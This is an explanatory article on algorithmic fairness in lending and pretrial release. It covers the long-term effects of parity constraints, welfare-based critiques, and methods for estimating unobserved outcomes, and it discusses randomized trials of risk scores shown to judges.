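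Liu and colleagues suggest instead directly maximizing the improvement in group A's score while limiting how much profit the bank gives up. The bank then lends to more of group A until it reaches the peak of the curve or the profit limit. In the example, it would make 20 more loans in group A at a cost of 10 units and keep its lending to group B the same. Group A would gain as much as under demographic parity. But the bank would have to know how loans affect borrowers' scores, which neither parity rule requires.

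### Real scores, assumed effects

To see whether these problems could arise with realistic data, Liu and colleagues ran a simulation using a sample of 301,536 US credit scores from 2003. The scores range from 300 to 850, and the data show how often people with each score defaulted, meaning they fell at least 90 days behind on a debt within the next 18 to 24 months. The simulation compared Black borrowers, who made up 18 percent of its population, with non-Hispanic White borrowers, who made up the other 82 percent.

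When a default cost the bank four times what it earned from a repaid loan, demographic parity led it to lend to so many Black borrowers that their average credit score fell. Equal opportunity and profit maximization had similar effects, and neither lowered the average. When a default cost ten times what a repaid loan earned, neither demographic parity nor equal opportunity lowered it. The bank then needed a 91 percent chance of repayment to break even, so without a fairness constraint it turned away many people whom a loan would have helped.

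The case for parity rules is stronger if the bank underestimates how often the disadvantaged group repays. Suppose the invented bank is right about the best 20 applicants in group A, but the rest of the group is 20 percentage points more likely to repay than it believes. The bank does not know this, so it makes the same decisions as before. With 900 applicants in group B, group A's average now rises by 19.5 points under demographic parity, 23.25 under equal opportunity, and 10.5 under profit maximization.

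Liu and colleagues prove that underestimating a group's scores reduces lending to it, with or without a parity rule. A rule that pushes the bank to lend more is then less likely to make it lend too much. The bank may be slow to discover the underestimate, since it sees repayment only for people who get a loan.

### When a smaller gap means fewer approvals for everyone

In the model above, parity can harm a group by giving it too many loans. Hu and Chen (2019), in *Fair Classification and Social Welfare*, found that a stricter fairness constraint can also reduce positive decisions in both groups. Suppose a bank approves 40 percent of one group and 60 percent of another, and a stricter rule lowers these shares to 38 and 55 percent. The gap narrows from 20 points to 17, but fewer people in each group get a loan.

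Hu and Chen studied a support vector machine, a type of classifier that draws a boundary between people who get a positive decision and people who do not. They limited how strongly group membership could be associated with a person's distance from the boundary. The limit is called ε, and a smaller ε is meant to be fairer. They tracked each person's classification as they varied ε.

Over some ranges, lowering ε worsened the classifier's fit to the data without changing anyone's decision. At certain points it moved a person across the decision boundary, sometimes to the disadvantage of the group the constraint was meant to help. Hu and Chen prove that some of these changes reduce the share of positive decisions in one group, leave the other no better off, and make the classifier less accurate. In the Adult dataset, drawn from US census records, some stricter settings gave both women and men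 fewer positive classifications than looser ones did.

The proof shows that a decision-maker who always prefers the smaller gap will sometimes choose a result that is worse for everyone, but it doesn't show how often this happens. Hu and Chen also measure a group's welfare by its share of positive decisions. That makes sense for a scholarship, but in Liu and colleagues' model an additional loan can harm the person who gets it. A lender that wants to help a group therefore cannot rely on either the gap in approvals or the number of approvals.

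### Whose interests the measures reflect

Kasy and Abebe (2020), in *Fairness, Equality, and Power in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, object that many definitions of fairness take the decision-maker's goal for granted and count only departures from it as unfair. A bank that could predict perfectly who would repay would maximize profit by lending to exactly those people. It would satisfy predictive parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds, and so count as fair by those definitions, however unequal the groups were in their ability to repay and whatever had caused that inequality.

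Kasy, whose later review makes the same objection, also proves an approximate version of this result. As a lender's profits approach those of a lender with perfect foresight, its error rates approach equality across groups. The result does not cover demographic parity, because that measure does not depend on who would repay.

Real lenders cannot predict repayment perfectly. The invented bank maximized its profit while lending to 32 percent of the people who would repay in one group and 88 percent in the other, a gap that can be seen in its error rates but not in its profits. If better predictions closed that gap, equal opportunity would give no reason to object to the inequality that remained.

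Kasy and Abebe also criticize these definitions for considering only the decision itself and ignoring inequality within groups. In one of their examples, a company hires from two groups of two people, each with one productive worker. Members of the advantaged group already have 1 unit of income, and any job adds 1 unit. A government subsidy leads the company to hire both members of the disadvantaged group and the productive member of the other, so the four incomes are 1, 1, 1 and 2. If the government ends the subsidy, the company hires only the two productive workers, and the incomes become 0, 1, 1 and 2. The company now satisfies predictive parity, which it did not before, but one person has lost their only income.

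An auditor can study an algorithm's causal effect on the distribution of welfare in the whole population. The auditor first chooses an outcome, such as income or days in jail, and a measure of welfare or inequality, then estimates how a decision affects that measure for each type of person. For each type, the auditor multiplies this effect by the change in the probability of the decision under the new algorithm, then averages the results. Estimating the effect requires data in which similar people received different decisions for reasons unrelated to their outcomes.

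Kasy and Abebe tried a version of this with the COMPAS data, treating a score above 4 as the decision and time in jail as the outcome. They compared the actual scores with two alternatives. One lowered Black defendants' scores by a point and raised White defendants' by a point. The other gave the highest score to everyone who went on to reoffend and the lowest to everyone else.

| | Reoffended among those scored above 4 (Black, White) | Average days in jail (Black, White) | Range covering the middle half of all defendants |
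|---|---|---|---|
| Scores adjusted by race | 67%, 55% | 49, 37 | 24 days |
| Actual scores | 64%, 60% | 53, 29 | 25 days |
| Perfect prediction | 100%, 100% | 66, 43 | 60 days |

Predictive parity improves with each row. The racial gap in jail time roughly doubles between the first row and the second and hardly changes after that, while inequality among all defendants grows sharply with perfect prediction. These estimates assume that risk scores were unrelated to other causes of jail time among defendants with the same recorded characteristics, which Kasy and Abebe call a strong assumption. The comparison also leaves out other important consequences, including those for victims, since a court with perfect predictions might prevent more crimes.

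More accurate prediction need not increase inequality in lending. In Liu and colleagues' model, defaulting lowers a person's credit score by 150 points, so refusing a loan to someone who would default prevents that drop. By contrast, someone who loses a job offer because an employer predicts their productivity better is worse off. Whether better prediction is good for the people it excludes depends on what the decision does to them, which is a reason to study effects directly.

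Kasy and Abebe end by asking who gets to choose the algorithm's goal. To help answer this, they work backwards from decisions to how much weight each person's welfare would need for those decisions to be justified. Suppose two loans cost the same, but one would raise a borrower's score by 20 points and the other would raise another borrower's by 40. Making only the first loan is justified only if a point for the first borrower counts at least twice as much as a point for the second. Few lenders choose such weights deliberately, but regulators could still ask them to defend the weights their decisions imply.

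### Learning from delayed effects

Liu and colleagues assume that the bank knows how loans affect scores. In *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees*, Weber, Metevier and colleagues (2022) introduced ELF (Enforcing Long-term Fairness), a method for lenders that do not know this. ELF uses data on what happened to past applicants, such as their savings rates two years after the bank's decision.

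ELF trains a candidate model on one part of the data and uses the rest to estimate how the protected group would have fared if the candidate had made the decisions. It gives more weight to past decisions that the candidate would make more often than the old model did. If the old model approved a certain type of applicant 25 percent of the time and the candidate would approve them 75 percent of the time, each approved applicant of that type gets a weight of three and each refused one gets a weight of one third.

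The bank also sets a standard for the group, such as its average savings rate under the old model, and a tolerance δ, such as 5 percent. ELF returns the candidate only if a statistical bound on its estimate shows that the group would meet the standard. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found". Weber and colleagues prove that ELF returns a model that fails the standard with probability at most δ. They also prove that, with enough data, ELF will find an acceptable model if one exists.

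Lenders may find the guarantee's conditions hard to meet. The old model must have had some chance of making every decision that the new one might make, so a bank that always refused people below a fixed score has no suitable data on lending to them. The effects of loans must also stay the same over time. Weber and colleagues acknowledge that this is a particular problem for delayed effects, because the economy may change during the years it takes the bank to collect the data.

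Other methods consider many rounds of decisions. *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* (Gohar, Tang and colleagues, 2024), a survey of this research, describes a common approach, which is to look for the policy with the highest total reward over time, subject to a fairness condition. One such condition, return parity, requires the expected total reward to be nearly the same for each group. A lender could satisfy it by making the better-off group worse off, so considering a longer period does not remove the leveling down problem.

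*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) addresses the problem that banks do not learn whether the applicants they refused would have repaid. In a simulated lending market, its method, SELLF, was as fair as a method given everyone's true outcome, and it earned a higher reward. The paper measured fairness by the gap in equal opportunity over time, so the result shows that a lender could maintain that kind of parity, but not that borrowers would be better off.

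### When people respond to the rule

ELF also assumes that a decision affects a person the same way whichever model made it, but people may change their behavior once they know how a bank makes decisions. Performative prediction is when using a model changes what it predicts. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes how Liu and colleagues' model can be rewritten as performative prediction, and cites studies in which a model trained to be fair became unfair after people started using it.

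Such changes can reinforce themselves. Gohar and colleagues give the example of police who patrol one area more heavily, record more incidents there as a result, and then use those records to justify sending more officers. In lending, people who can't get a loan may have no chance to build the credit history that would get them approved.

Penn and Patty (2026), in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, study people who decide how to behave before they are classified. In lending, this could mean deciding whether to pay bills on time in order to qualify for a loan. Let c be the cost to a person of paying on time and r how much better approval is than refusal. Write TPR and FPR for the chances of approval with and without paying on time. The person then pays on time if

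r(TPR − FPR) ≥ c.

The base rate in each group therefore depends on the lender's error rates and on r, which Penn and Patty call the stakes. Chouldechova's impossibility theorem treats base rates as fixed. A lender that can change the stakes may be able to make the base rates equal and so satisfy both equalized odds and predictive parity.

Suppose TPR is 80 percent and FPR is 30 percent in two groups, X and Y, and approval is worth 2 units. Everyone whose cost of paying on time is at most 1 unit then does so. As in one of Penn and Patty's examples, costs follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, centered on 0 in group X and on 1 in group Y. About 84 percent of group X pay on time, but only 50 percent of group Y do. Among approved applicants, 93 percent of group X and 73 percent of group Y pay on time, so predictive parity fails. If approval is instead worth 4 units to members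 of group Y, 84 percent of them also pay on time, and all the statistics match across the two groups.

Penn and Patty prove that some set of stakes always makes this possible without discouraging good behavior. If costs are consistently higher in one group, as in the example, the stakes must differ between groups. Otherwise, equal stakes can be enough, but sometimes only if they discourage people from paying on time.

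Equalizing the statistics can mean that the same decision has different consequences for different groups. Penn and Patty present this as a trade-off to consider and do not recommend it. The statistics also do not show whether people benefit. Since r is the difference between approval and refusal, a lender could double it for group Y by offering better loans to people it approves or by making refusal harsher. Both would lead to the same behavior and error rates, but the first would make group Y better off and the second would make it worse off.

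### Evidence from real borrowers

Almost none of these results come from following real borrowers after a lender changed its rules. Liu and colleagues used real credit scores and default rates, but assumed how much a loan would change a score and how much the bank would earn or lose. SELLF's borrowers were simulated, Penn and Patty's results are theoretical, and Hu and Chen's data do not concern loans. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (2026), the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues that the statistical properties of algorithms have "at best a nebulous relationship" with what happens to people. These models give reasons to expect this, but they do not measure the relationship.

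The results depend heavily on the assumed numbers. If a default in the invented example lowered a borrower's score by 75 points instead of 150, a loan would help anyone with a better than even chance of repaying. With 900 applicants in group B, demographic parity would then raise group A's average score by 15 points, compared with 12 under profit maximization. With the 150-point penalty, demographic parity lowered group A's average by 7.5 points.

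A credit score is also an incomplete measure of welfare. A borrower may use a loan to buy a car and keep a job, or may fall into debt long before missing a payment. To measure such effects, a lender could approve a random share of applicants near its threshold and follow all of them, including those it refused, for several years. That would also provide the kind of data ELF needs.

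## Pretrial release: estimating outcomes that were never observed

When a judge jails a defendant until trial, nobody finds out whether the defendant would have missed a hearing or been arrested again if released. *The Selective Labels Problem* uses bail to describe this difficulty. The cases with known outcomes are not a random sample, because judges chose whom to release. A lender can approve a few applicants at random from those it would refuse, to see whether they repay, but courts can't easily do the same with defendants.

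Suppose a court releases 70 of 100 defendants, and 14 of those released miss court. If it had released everyone, between 14 and 44 people would have missed court, depending on what the other 30 would have done. Applying the released defendants' 20 percent rate to all 100 gives an estimate of 20, which is right only if the jailed defendants were just as likely to miss court. Judges, however, try to jail the riskier defendants.

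Error rates have the same gap. Suppose a risk tool labels 40 of the 100 defendants as high risk.

| | Released, missed court | Released, appeared | Detained, outcome unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Low risk | 6 | 44 | 10 |

Among released defendants, the tool's false positive rate is 12 of 56, or 21 percent, and its false negative rate is 6 of 14, or 43 percent. Among all 100 defendants, the false positive rate could be from 18 to 42 percent and the false negative rate from 18 to 67 percent. An audit for equalized odds requires both rates for every group. If judges detain more people in one group than in another, a gap in the measured rates may reflect the judges' choices rather than the tool. Only measures that don't use outcomes, such as demographic parity, avoid this problem.

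### Studying only the people with known outcomes

The simplest response is to leave out everyone whose outcome is missing. Corbett-Davies and colleagues did this in 2017 when they used ProPublica's COMPAS data to estimate what would be lost by imposing parity constraints in Broward County. They kept 3,377 Black and White defendants who had either been arrested for a violent crime within two years or spent at least two years out of custody without such an arrest.

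The researchers trained their own model to predict violent reoffending, without using race, and imagined a court that detains 30 percent of defendants. With a single risk threshold, the court would detain 40 percent of Black defendants and 18 percent of White defendants. Among defendants who were not later arrested for a violent crime, it would detain 32 percent of Black defendants and 14 percent of White defendants. The researchers then found the best policy under each of three constraints, with the same number of detentions.

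| Constraint | Share of detainees whom the single threshold would release | Estimated increase in violent crime |
|---|---|---|
| Equal detention rates | 17% | 9% |
| Equal false positive rates | 14% | 7% |
| Equal detention rates among people with similar numbers of past convictions | 10% | 4% |

In a court with 1,000 defendants, the first row means that 51 of the 300 people in jail are there in place of 51 higher-risk people. The increases are relative, so if released defendants commit 100 violent crimes under the single threshold, they commit about 109 under equal detention rates.

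These figures show that the trade-off can be substantial, but they leave out people who spent much of the two years in custody, except those with a violent arrest. The people left out may well have been riskier than the rest. The study also counted arrests over two years, whereas pretrial detention prevents crime only until the case ends, so detention probably prevents fewer crimes than the figures suggest. And arrests are an imperfect record of crime.

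The numbers also depend on what the court does with people above the threshold. Corbett-Davies and colleagues point out that a court could raise the threshold for everyone, or supervise risky defendants in the community instead of jailing them, which would reduce the harm done by a mistaken label.

### Estimating from similar defendants

To include the people in jail, an analyst has to estimate what they would have done if released. Suppose the invented court's records also show who had missed a court date before.

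| | Defendants | Released | Missed court after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| No earlier missed date | 60 | 50 | 5 |
| Earlier missed date | 40 | 20 | 9 |

Regression adjustment applies the rates among released defendants to everyone with the same recorded traits. Ten percent of the first 60 defendants is 6, and 45 percent of the other 40 is 18, so releasing everyone would lead to 24 missed court dates. When there are many traits, a statistical model estimates the rates.

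Inverse probability weighting gives the same answer without predicting who will miss court. The judges released five sixths of the defendants who had never missed a court date, so each one released counts as 1.2 defendants. They released half of those who had missed a date before, so each one released counts as 2. The 5 missed dates in the first group therefore count as 6, and the 9 in the second group count as 18.

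The doubly robust estimator combines the two methods. Let m(X) be the predicted chance that a defendant with recorded traits X will miss court if released, and let e(X) be the estimated chance that a judge releases such a defendant. R is 1 for release and 0 for detention, and Y is 1 if a released defendant missed court and 0 otherwise. The estimated rate of missed dates if the court releases everyone is the average, over all defendants, of

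m(X) + [R / e(X)] × [Y − m(X)].

For a defendant in jail, R is 0, so the second term, which contains the unknown Y, is zero and only the prediction remains. For a released defendant, the second term corrects the prediction by its error, with more weight for the kinds of people judges seldom release.

The estimator is called doubly robust because it needs only one of its two models to be right. Suppose the analyst wrongly predicts a 20 percent risk for everyone, which adds up to 20 missed dates. Released defendants with no earlier missed date missed 5 dates against a predicted 10, and multiplying this error of −5 by their weight of 1.2 gives −6. Those with an earlier missed date missed 9 against a predicted 4, and multiplying this error of 5 by their weight of 2 gives 10. The corrected total is 20 − 6 + 10 = 24, the same as before.

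If the predictions are right but the analyst wrongly thinks every defendant had a 70 percent chance of release, the estimate is again 24. The errors within each group add up to zero, so the wrong weights don't change the estimate. If the analyst makes both mistakes, the estimate is 20, no better than the natural guess.

### When the estimates go wrong

All three methods assume unconfoundedness, meaning that judges' choices are unrelated to risk among people with the same recorded traits. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) point out in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* that this assumption can fail if a judge reacts to a defendant's demeanor, which the data do not include.

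Suppose the judges noticed real signs of risk in the 30 people they detained, each of whom was twice as likely to miss court as released defendants with the same record. Releasing everyone would then lead to 34 missed court dates. The three methods would still give 24, so their agreement doesn't show that the estimate is right.

These records don't show the mistake, but comparing judges may expose it if they differ in strictness and are assigned cases at random. Suppose that, among people with no earlier missed court date, those released by a lenient judge miss court more often than those released by a strict judge. Then the strict judge is probably responding to something that isn't in the records.

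The methods also need overlap, meaning that judges release at least some defendants of every kind. If a court releases only 1 of 50 people charged with murder, weighting makes that person represent all 50, and the estimate for the group is either 0 or 50 missed court dates. The weight of 50 makes this problem easy to spot. Regression can hide it, because the model will predict the behavior of murder defendants from that of people facing other charges. Very different predictions from equally reasonable models are a warning sign.

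Another assumption is that old data still describe the present. Liu, Raji and colleagues cite the term "zombie predictions" for scores that overestimate risk because they don't reflect recent reforms, such as new services that help released defendants. The error shows up later, when people miss court less often than the model predicted.

A court can use the same estimates to value a policy that nobody has tried. Suppose the invented court considers jailing everyone with an earlier missed date, and counts one detention as equal in harm to 0.3 missed dates. The policy would prevent 18 missed dates by the adjusted estimate, and its 40 detentions would do as much harm as 12, for a net gain of 6. But the court knows the outcomes of only 20 of these 40 people. If the other 20 would all have appeared, the policy prevents 9 missed dates and its value is −3. If they would all have missed court, it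 prevents 29 and its value is 17. The decision therefore depends on whether the adjusted estimate is believable.

### Testing a model against judges

Analysts can test some policies without guessing anyone's outcome. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants, of whom 22 miss court. A strict judge with similar defendants releases 80, of whom 18 miss court. The strict judge's 10 additional detentions seem to have prevented 4 missed court dates. An analyst can have a model choose 10 people to detain from the 90 whom the lenient judge released. If 7 of those 10 missed court, detaining them would have prevented 7 missed dates with the same number of detentions.

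Researchers call this comparison "contraction." It uses only recorded outcomes, but it cannot test a policy that releases more people than the most lenient judge does.

Jon Kleinberg, Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues used this idea in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* in 2018, with New York City records from 2008 to 2013. They trained a model on released defendants to predict from charges, criminal records and age who would miss a court date. In their main simulation, the model ranked all defendants and detained the riskiest. This could cut missed court dates by up to 24.7 percent with the same number of people in jail, or cut the number of people in jail by up to 41.9 percent with no increase in missed court dates.

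Both figures rely partly on estimates, because following the model would mean releasing some people whom judges had jailed, and the researchers inferred their outcomes from similar defendants who were released. Another result uses only observed outcomes. Judges released 48.5 percent of the 1 percent of defendants with the highest predicted risk, and 56.3 percent of those released failed to appear, so judges were releasing some people with a very high chance of missing court.

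That does not prove the judges were mistaken. A judge may release a defendant who is likely to miss a hearing because the defendant is the only person caring for several children. A model that predicts missed hearings does not account for the children, so it can appear to outperform a judge who also has other legitimate aims.

The economist Ashesh Rambachan later examined 758,027 pretrial decisions in New York City. Rambachan estimated that at least 20 percent of judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct from defendants' characteristics, according to Courthouse News' *can algorithms help judges make decisions*. Rambachan stresses that replacing judges with an algorithm would not necessarily be better, because whether it is an improvement depends on the goals of the justice system.

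The methods behind the Broward and New York results are more useful today than the percentages, which describe people arrested more than a decade ago. New York has since restricted cash bail, so its judges now make decisions about a different group of defendants.

### Comparing lenient and strict judges

Differences in judges' release rates can also help estimate the risk of detained defendants. Suppose defendants are assigned to judges at random. When judges release 60 percent of defendants, 18 percent of those released miss court. That share rises to 20 percent for judges who release 70 percent, 22 percent for those who release 80 percent, and 24 percent for those who release 90 percent. Extending the line to a hypothetical judge who releases everyone gives 26 percent. Such a judge would have no missing outcomes, so this figure estimates the average risk of all defendants. It is slightly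 above the 24 percent estimated by adjustment, which suggests that judges detained people who were a little riskier than their records implied.

In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022) applied this method to 595,186 New York City cases handled by 268 judges from 2008 to 2013. A rotating schedule assigns judges to court shifts, so defendants arrested at about the same time and place come before different judges more or less by chance. Judges released 76.7 percent of White defendants and 69.5 percent of Black defendants, a gap that narrowed to 6.8 percentage points after the researchers accounted for court and time.

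They wanted to know how much of this gap would remain between White and Black defendants with the same potential for misconduct, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest. Let Y be 1 for a defendant who would commit misconduct if released and 0 otherwise, and let μ be the average of Y in a racial group. The share of people in the group who would cause no trouble and whom judges release is

P(R = 1 | Y = 0) = P(R = 1 and Y = 0) / (1 − μ).

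We can calculate the numerator of this fraction from the records, which show who was released and committed no misconduct. A similar formula, with μ as the denominator, applies to people who would commit misconduct. The only unknown for each group is therefore its average risk, μ, which we can estimate by comparing judges.

The most flexible of three ways of extending the line gave an average risk of misconduct of 34.6 percent for White defendants and 43.6 percent for Black defendants. A rough calculation from these estimates and the study's overall rates indicates that judges released about 86 percent of White defendants and 82 percent of Black defendants who would not commit misconduct. Among those who would, judges released about 59 percent of White defendants and 53 percent of Black defendants.

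After accounting for court and time, Arnold and colleagues attribute 4.2 of the 6.8 points to unequal treatment of people with the same misconduct potential, and the rest to differences in average risk. When they extend the line in the other two ways, they attribute 5.4 points to unequal treatment. About 87 percent of judges released White defendants more readily than Black defendants with the same misconduct potential.

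When the researchers adjusted for charges and criminal records, the 4.2-point disparity fell by 0.7 points. They prefer the unadjusted figure. If police have arrested Black people more readily in the past, a judge who relies on arrest records can treat equally risky people unequally without considering race, and adjusting for those records would hide that unequal treatment.

### How far to trust the comparison

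The comparison of judges depends on defendants being assigned to them by chance. Arnold and colleagues tested whether defendants' traits predicted how lenient their judge was. They found no statistically significant relationship overall, although the result for Black defendants was fairly close to significance (p = 0.101). The test would probably have detected a tendency for lenient judges to receive safer defendants, at least if recorded traits reflected that difference.

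The estimate also depends on the assumption that judges affect misconduct only by deciding whether to release people. If lenient judges also spoke to defendants in ways that made them more likely to return, the line would reflect that effect as well as differences in risk. Arnold and colleagues say they cannot test this assumption directly, but consider it reasonable because bail judges make only one decision in each case.

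Extending the line is also risky because no judge releases everyone. If the relationship bends sharply beyond the most lenient judge, the estimate will be wrong. Straight and curved lines fit the data equally well but end at different points, so the estimate depends on which line is used. It ranged from 31.9 to 34.6 percent for White defendants and from 39.4 to 43.6 percent for Black defendants.

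The researchers also tested the method on a quantity they already knew. They used recorded traits to predict each defendant's misconduct, hid the predictions for people in jail, and extended the line as before. The margin of error for their most flexible version included the true average for Black defendants and narrowly excluded it for White defendants. This is encouraging, but the test does not cover information that judges saw but the records omit.

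The 4.2 points are a weighted average of two gaps between groups, one in the release rates of people who would commit misconduct and one in the release rates of people who would not. The measure is therefore close to a test of equalized odds. Like other error rates, these release rates can differ between groups even if every judge applies one risk threshold to everyone. Arnold and colleagues used a further model to look for causes and found both racial bias and statistical discrimination, in which judges act on accurate information about groups that differ in average risk or in how well judges can predict it. The size of the gap alone therefore does not show how much of it a fairer standard would remove.

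The researchers estimate that judges could close the gap either by releasing about 2,609 more Black defendants a year or by detaining about 2,609 more White defendants. Releasing more Black defendants would bring roughly $78 million a year in additional earnings and government benefits, based on an earlier study of how release affects defendants.

### Working with a range

An analyst who does not trust any of these assumptions can still report a range, such as the range of 14 to 44 missed dates, which requires no assumptions about the people in jail. The same reasoning puts the average risk in New York between 20.4 and 43.7 percent for White defendants and between 23.1 and 53.6 percent for Black defendants. These ranges are too wide to show which group was riskier on average.

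The ranges are narrower for lenient judges. If a judge in the invented court releases 90 of 100 defendants and 22 miss court, only 10 outcomes are unknown, so between 22 and 32 would miss court if all 100 were released. If defendants are assigned to judges by chance, the same range applies to every judge's defendants. Using judges who release about 80 percent of defendants, Arnold and colleagues calculated that unequal treatment accounts for between 2 and 9 points of New York's racial gap. Using judges who release about 90 percent, the range is 4 to 7 points. The finding that judges treated equally risky people unequally therefore doesn't depend on how the line is extended, although it still depends on chance assignment.

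A range can also show how wrong an assumption would have to be to change the conclusion. If White defendants' risk is 34.6 percent, Black defendants' risk would have to be 51.6 percent for the unequal treatment to disappear. That 17-point difference is nearly twice the 9 points the researchers estimated.

A court can do the same for its own decisions, even if its judges know things that aren't in the data. In the invented court, 10 defendants with no earlier missed date are in jail, and 10 percent of released defendants with the same record missed court. If one detention is as bad as 0.3 missed dates, releasing these 10 is worthwhile as long as their risk is below 30 percent. Releasing them would be a mistake only if the judges had picked out people more than three times as likely to miss court as released defendants with the same record. If a judge can describe what sets such people apart,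 the court has a reason to start recording it. How much the judges know cannot be determined from the data alone, so someone has to defend the chosen limit. If the limit is too small, the resulting range will look precise but may exclude the true value.

Ranges are most useful when they lead to a clear decision. The value of jailing everyone who had previously missed a court date was between −3 and 17, which does not show whether the policy is worth adopting. The court could first try a small change, such as releasing some of the people its judges disagree about, and track what happens.

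### When treatment makes a good prediction look wrong

Missing outcomes also affect the evaluation of tools that lead to help instead of jail. Suppose 200 defendants are released, 100 in group A and 100 in group B. A tool gives each of them a 40 percent risk of missing court, which is exactly right for people who get no help. The court's support program, which halves the risk, reaches 80 people in group A and 20 in group B.

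| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Missed court with help | 16 of 80 | 4 of 20 |
| Missed court without help | 8 of 20 | 32 of 80 |
| Missed court overall | 24% | 36% |

The program accounts for the entire difference between the scores and what happened, but an auditor who compares the two will conclude that the tool is inaccurate and biased against group A, because it appears to overestimate risk by 16 points in group A and by 4 points in group B. If the tool were retrained on these records, the new scores would be 24 percent for group A and 36 percent for group B. The court might then move its help to group B, and group A's risk would rise again.

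Amanda Coston and colleagues proposed a solution in 2020, known as counterfactual evaluation, which compares each score with what would have happened without the intervention. Neher and Wolfson (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance*, write the average error for people with traits z as

δ⁰(z) = E[Y⁰ − s | Z = z],

where s is the score and Y⁰ is the person's outcome without treatment. In the example, 40 percent of the people without help missed court in each group, so if the program chose people without regard to their remaining differences in risk, δ⁰ is zero for both groups. The tool is accurate and the program works. Neher and Wolfson estimate Y⁰ with the doubly robust method, this time treating the outcomes of people who received treatment as the missing ones.

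Their 2026 paper adds a way to search for groups that an auditor might not think to check. The method repeatedly splits people by the trait most strongly linked to a mismatch between scores and estimated untreated outcomes, and stops when the remaining differences could be due to chance. Neher and Wolfson tested it on six models that predict death after a heart attack, using data from a large clinical trial. The models' performance varied consistently with age, sex, blood pressure and the severity of heart failure. A court could use the same method to look for errors among, say, young women with no previous arrests.

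Courts often have more than two options. Liu, Raji and colleagues discuss supervised release, which means electronic monitoring in Cook County, Illinois, but included counselors and social services in a pilot program in Queens, New York. A score trained on everyone's outcomes mixes people whom courts treated differently, so a 20 percent risk may describe either a low-risk person who got no help or a high-risk person who did. Liu, Raji and colleagues therefore recommend considering the court's possible decisions from the start, and predicting outcomes separately for each option where that is useful. These predictions should also stay more accurate when a program ends or a tool moves to another court, because they do not depend on how many people used to get help.

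Counterfactual evaluation fails if a court follows the tool too closely. If the program had reached everyone with a score of 40 percent, the records would contain no untreated people with that score, and no method could estimate their risk without using data from people with lower scores. This problem is easy to see because the estimated chance of treatment is 100 percent. It is harder to notice if caseworkers chose the people they thought most likely to miss court, which would make the untreated group look safer than the whole group was. A court planning such a program could start it in a few randomly chosen courtrooms and use the others to measure what happens without it.

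## Risk scores shown to judges and caseworkers: what trials found

Courts and child protection agencies that use risk scores usually show them to a person, who then makes the decision. Suppose the scores conflict with what a judge plans to do for 20 of 100 defendants. After seeing the scores, the judge changes 5 decisions, and one of those 5 defendants behaves differently as a result. An auditor would grade the tool on all 100 predictions, even though they changed only 5 decisions. An accurate tool can therefore have almost no effect, and the same tool can have different effects in different courts.

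### What a trial of access can show

Researchers can measure the effect of showing judges a risk score by randomly choosing the cases in which the judge sees it. Comparing those cases with the rest shows how access to the score changes decisions and what happens afterwards. The comparison does not directly show what would happen if the court followed the score automatically, because a judge decided every case.

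In *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) report early results from what they believe was the first trial of algorithmic risk scores in a criminal court. The trial, in Dane County, Wisconsin, tested the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which dozens of US jurisdictions use. The PSA rates a defendant's risk of missing court and of committing a new crime, each from 1 to 6, and flags a raised risk of violence. Its nine inputs cover age and criminal history, but not race or sex. A separate formula turns the ratings into a recommendation.

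At the first hearing, a judicial officer, whom the researchers call a judge, chooses between a signature bond, which is a promise to return to court, and cash bail, which is money the defendant must deposit to leave jail. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, court staff handed out the PSA report only if the case number ended in an even digit. The lawyers saw it too, so the trial measured the effect of giving the report to both the judge and the lawyers. With or without the report, the judge had a police account of the arrest and sometimes heard about the defendant's job and family.

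The early results cover 1,891 people arrested in the first year.

| | Without the score | With the score |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, new arrest | 211 (22.4%) | 202 (21.3%) |
| Signature bond, no new arrest | 494 (52.4%) | 503 (53.1%) |
| Cash bail | 238 (25.2%) | 243 (25.6%) |

Nobody knows which people given cash bail would have avoided a new arrest on a signature bond, so these figures do not show how often the judge was wrong. But *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) proves that the trial can show whether the score changed the number of mistakes. Everyone who would not be arrested again on a signature bond gets either that bond, which is the right decision, or cash bail, which is unnecessary. Because cases were assigned at random, the share of such people should be the same with and without the score. So if access to the score raises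 the share of cases with a signature bond and no new arrest by one percentage point, it must lower the share with unnecessary bail by one percentage point.

In the table, the share of signature bonds followed by a new arrest was 1.1 points lower with access, and by this reasoning unnecessary bail was 0.7 points lower. Chance could easily produce differences this small in a trial of this size. Ben-Michael and colleagues, using a slightly updated version of the data, found no significant change in either kind of mistake.

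The comparison assumes that the score affects defendants only through the judge's decision, and that seeing a score in one case does not affect the judge's decisions in others. A judge who sees scores in half the cases might learn from them and decide the other half differently, which would hide part of the effect. Ben-Michael and colleagues included only each person's first arrest, partly to make this assumption more believable. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) reassigned some of the Dane County cases to simulated judges to study how judges' responses can bias the estimated effect.

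### Judge alone, judge with the score, and score alone

The judge gave 705 signature bonds in each half of the trial, but to slightly different kinds of people. In the preprint of the same paper, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) report that the judge's decision matched the PSA's recommendation in 70 percent of cases without the score and 76 percent with it. In most cases where the two differed, the recommendation was cash bail and the judge chose a signature bond.

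We can use these disagreements to compare the judge with the PSA alone, even though the PSA never decided a case. Among the 943 people whose scores the judge did not see, 195 got a signature bond against the PSA's recommendation, so we know whether they were arrested again. Another 89 got cash bail although the PSA recommended a signature bond, and nobody knows whether they would have been arrested again if they had been given one. If 49 of the 195 were arrested again, the judge was right about 146 of them and the PSA about 49. Even if the PSA was also right about all 89 of the others, it was right in only 138 disagreements, fewer than the judge's 146.

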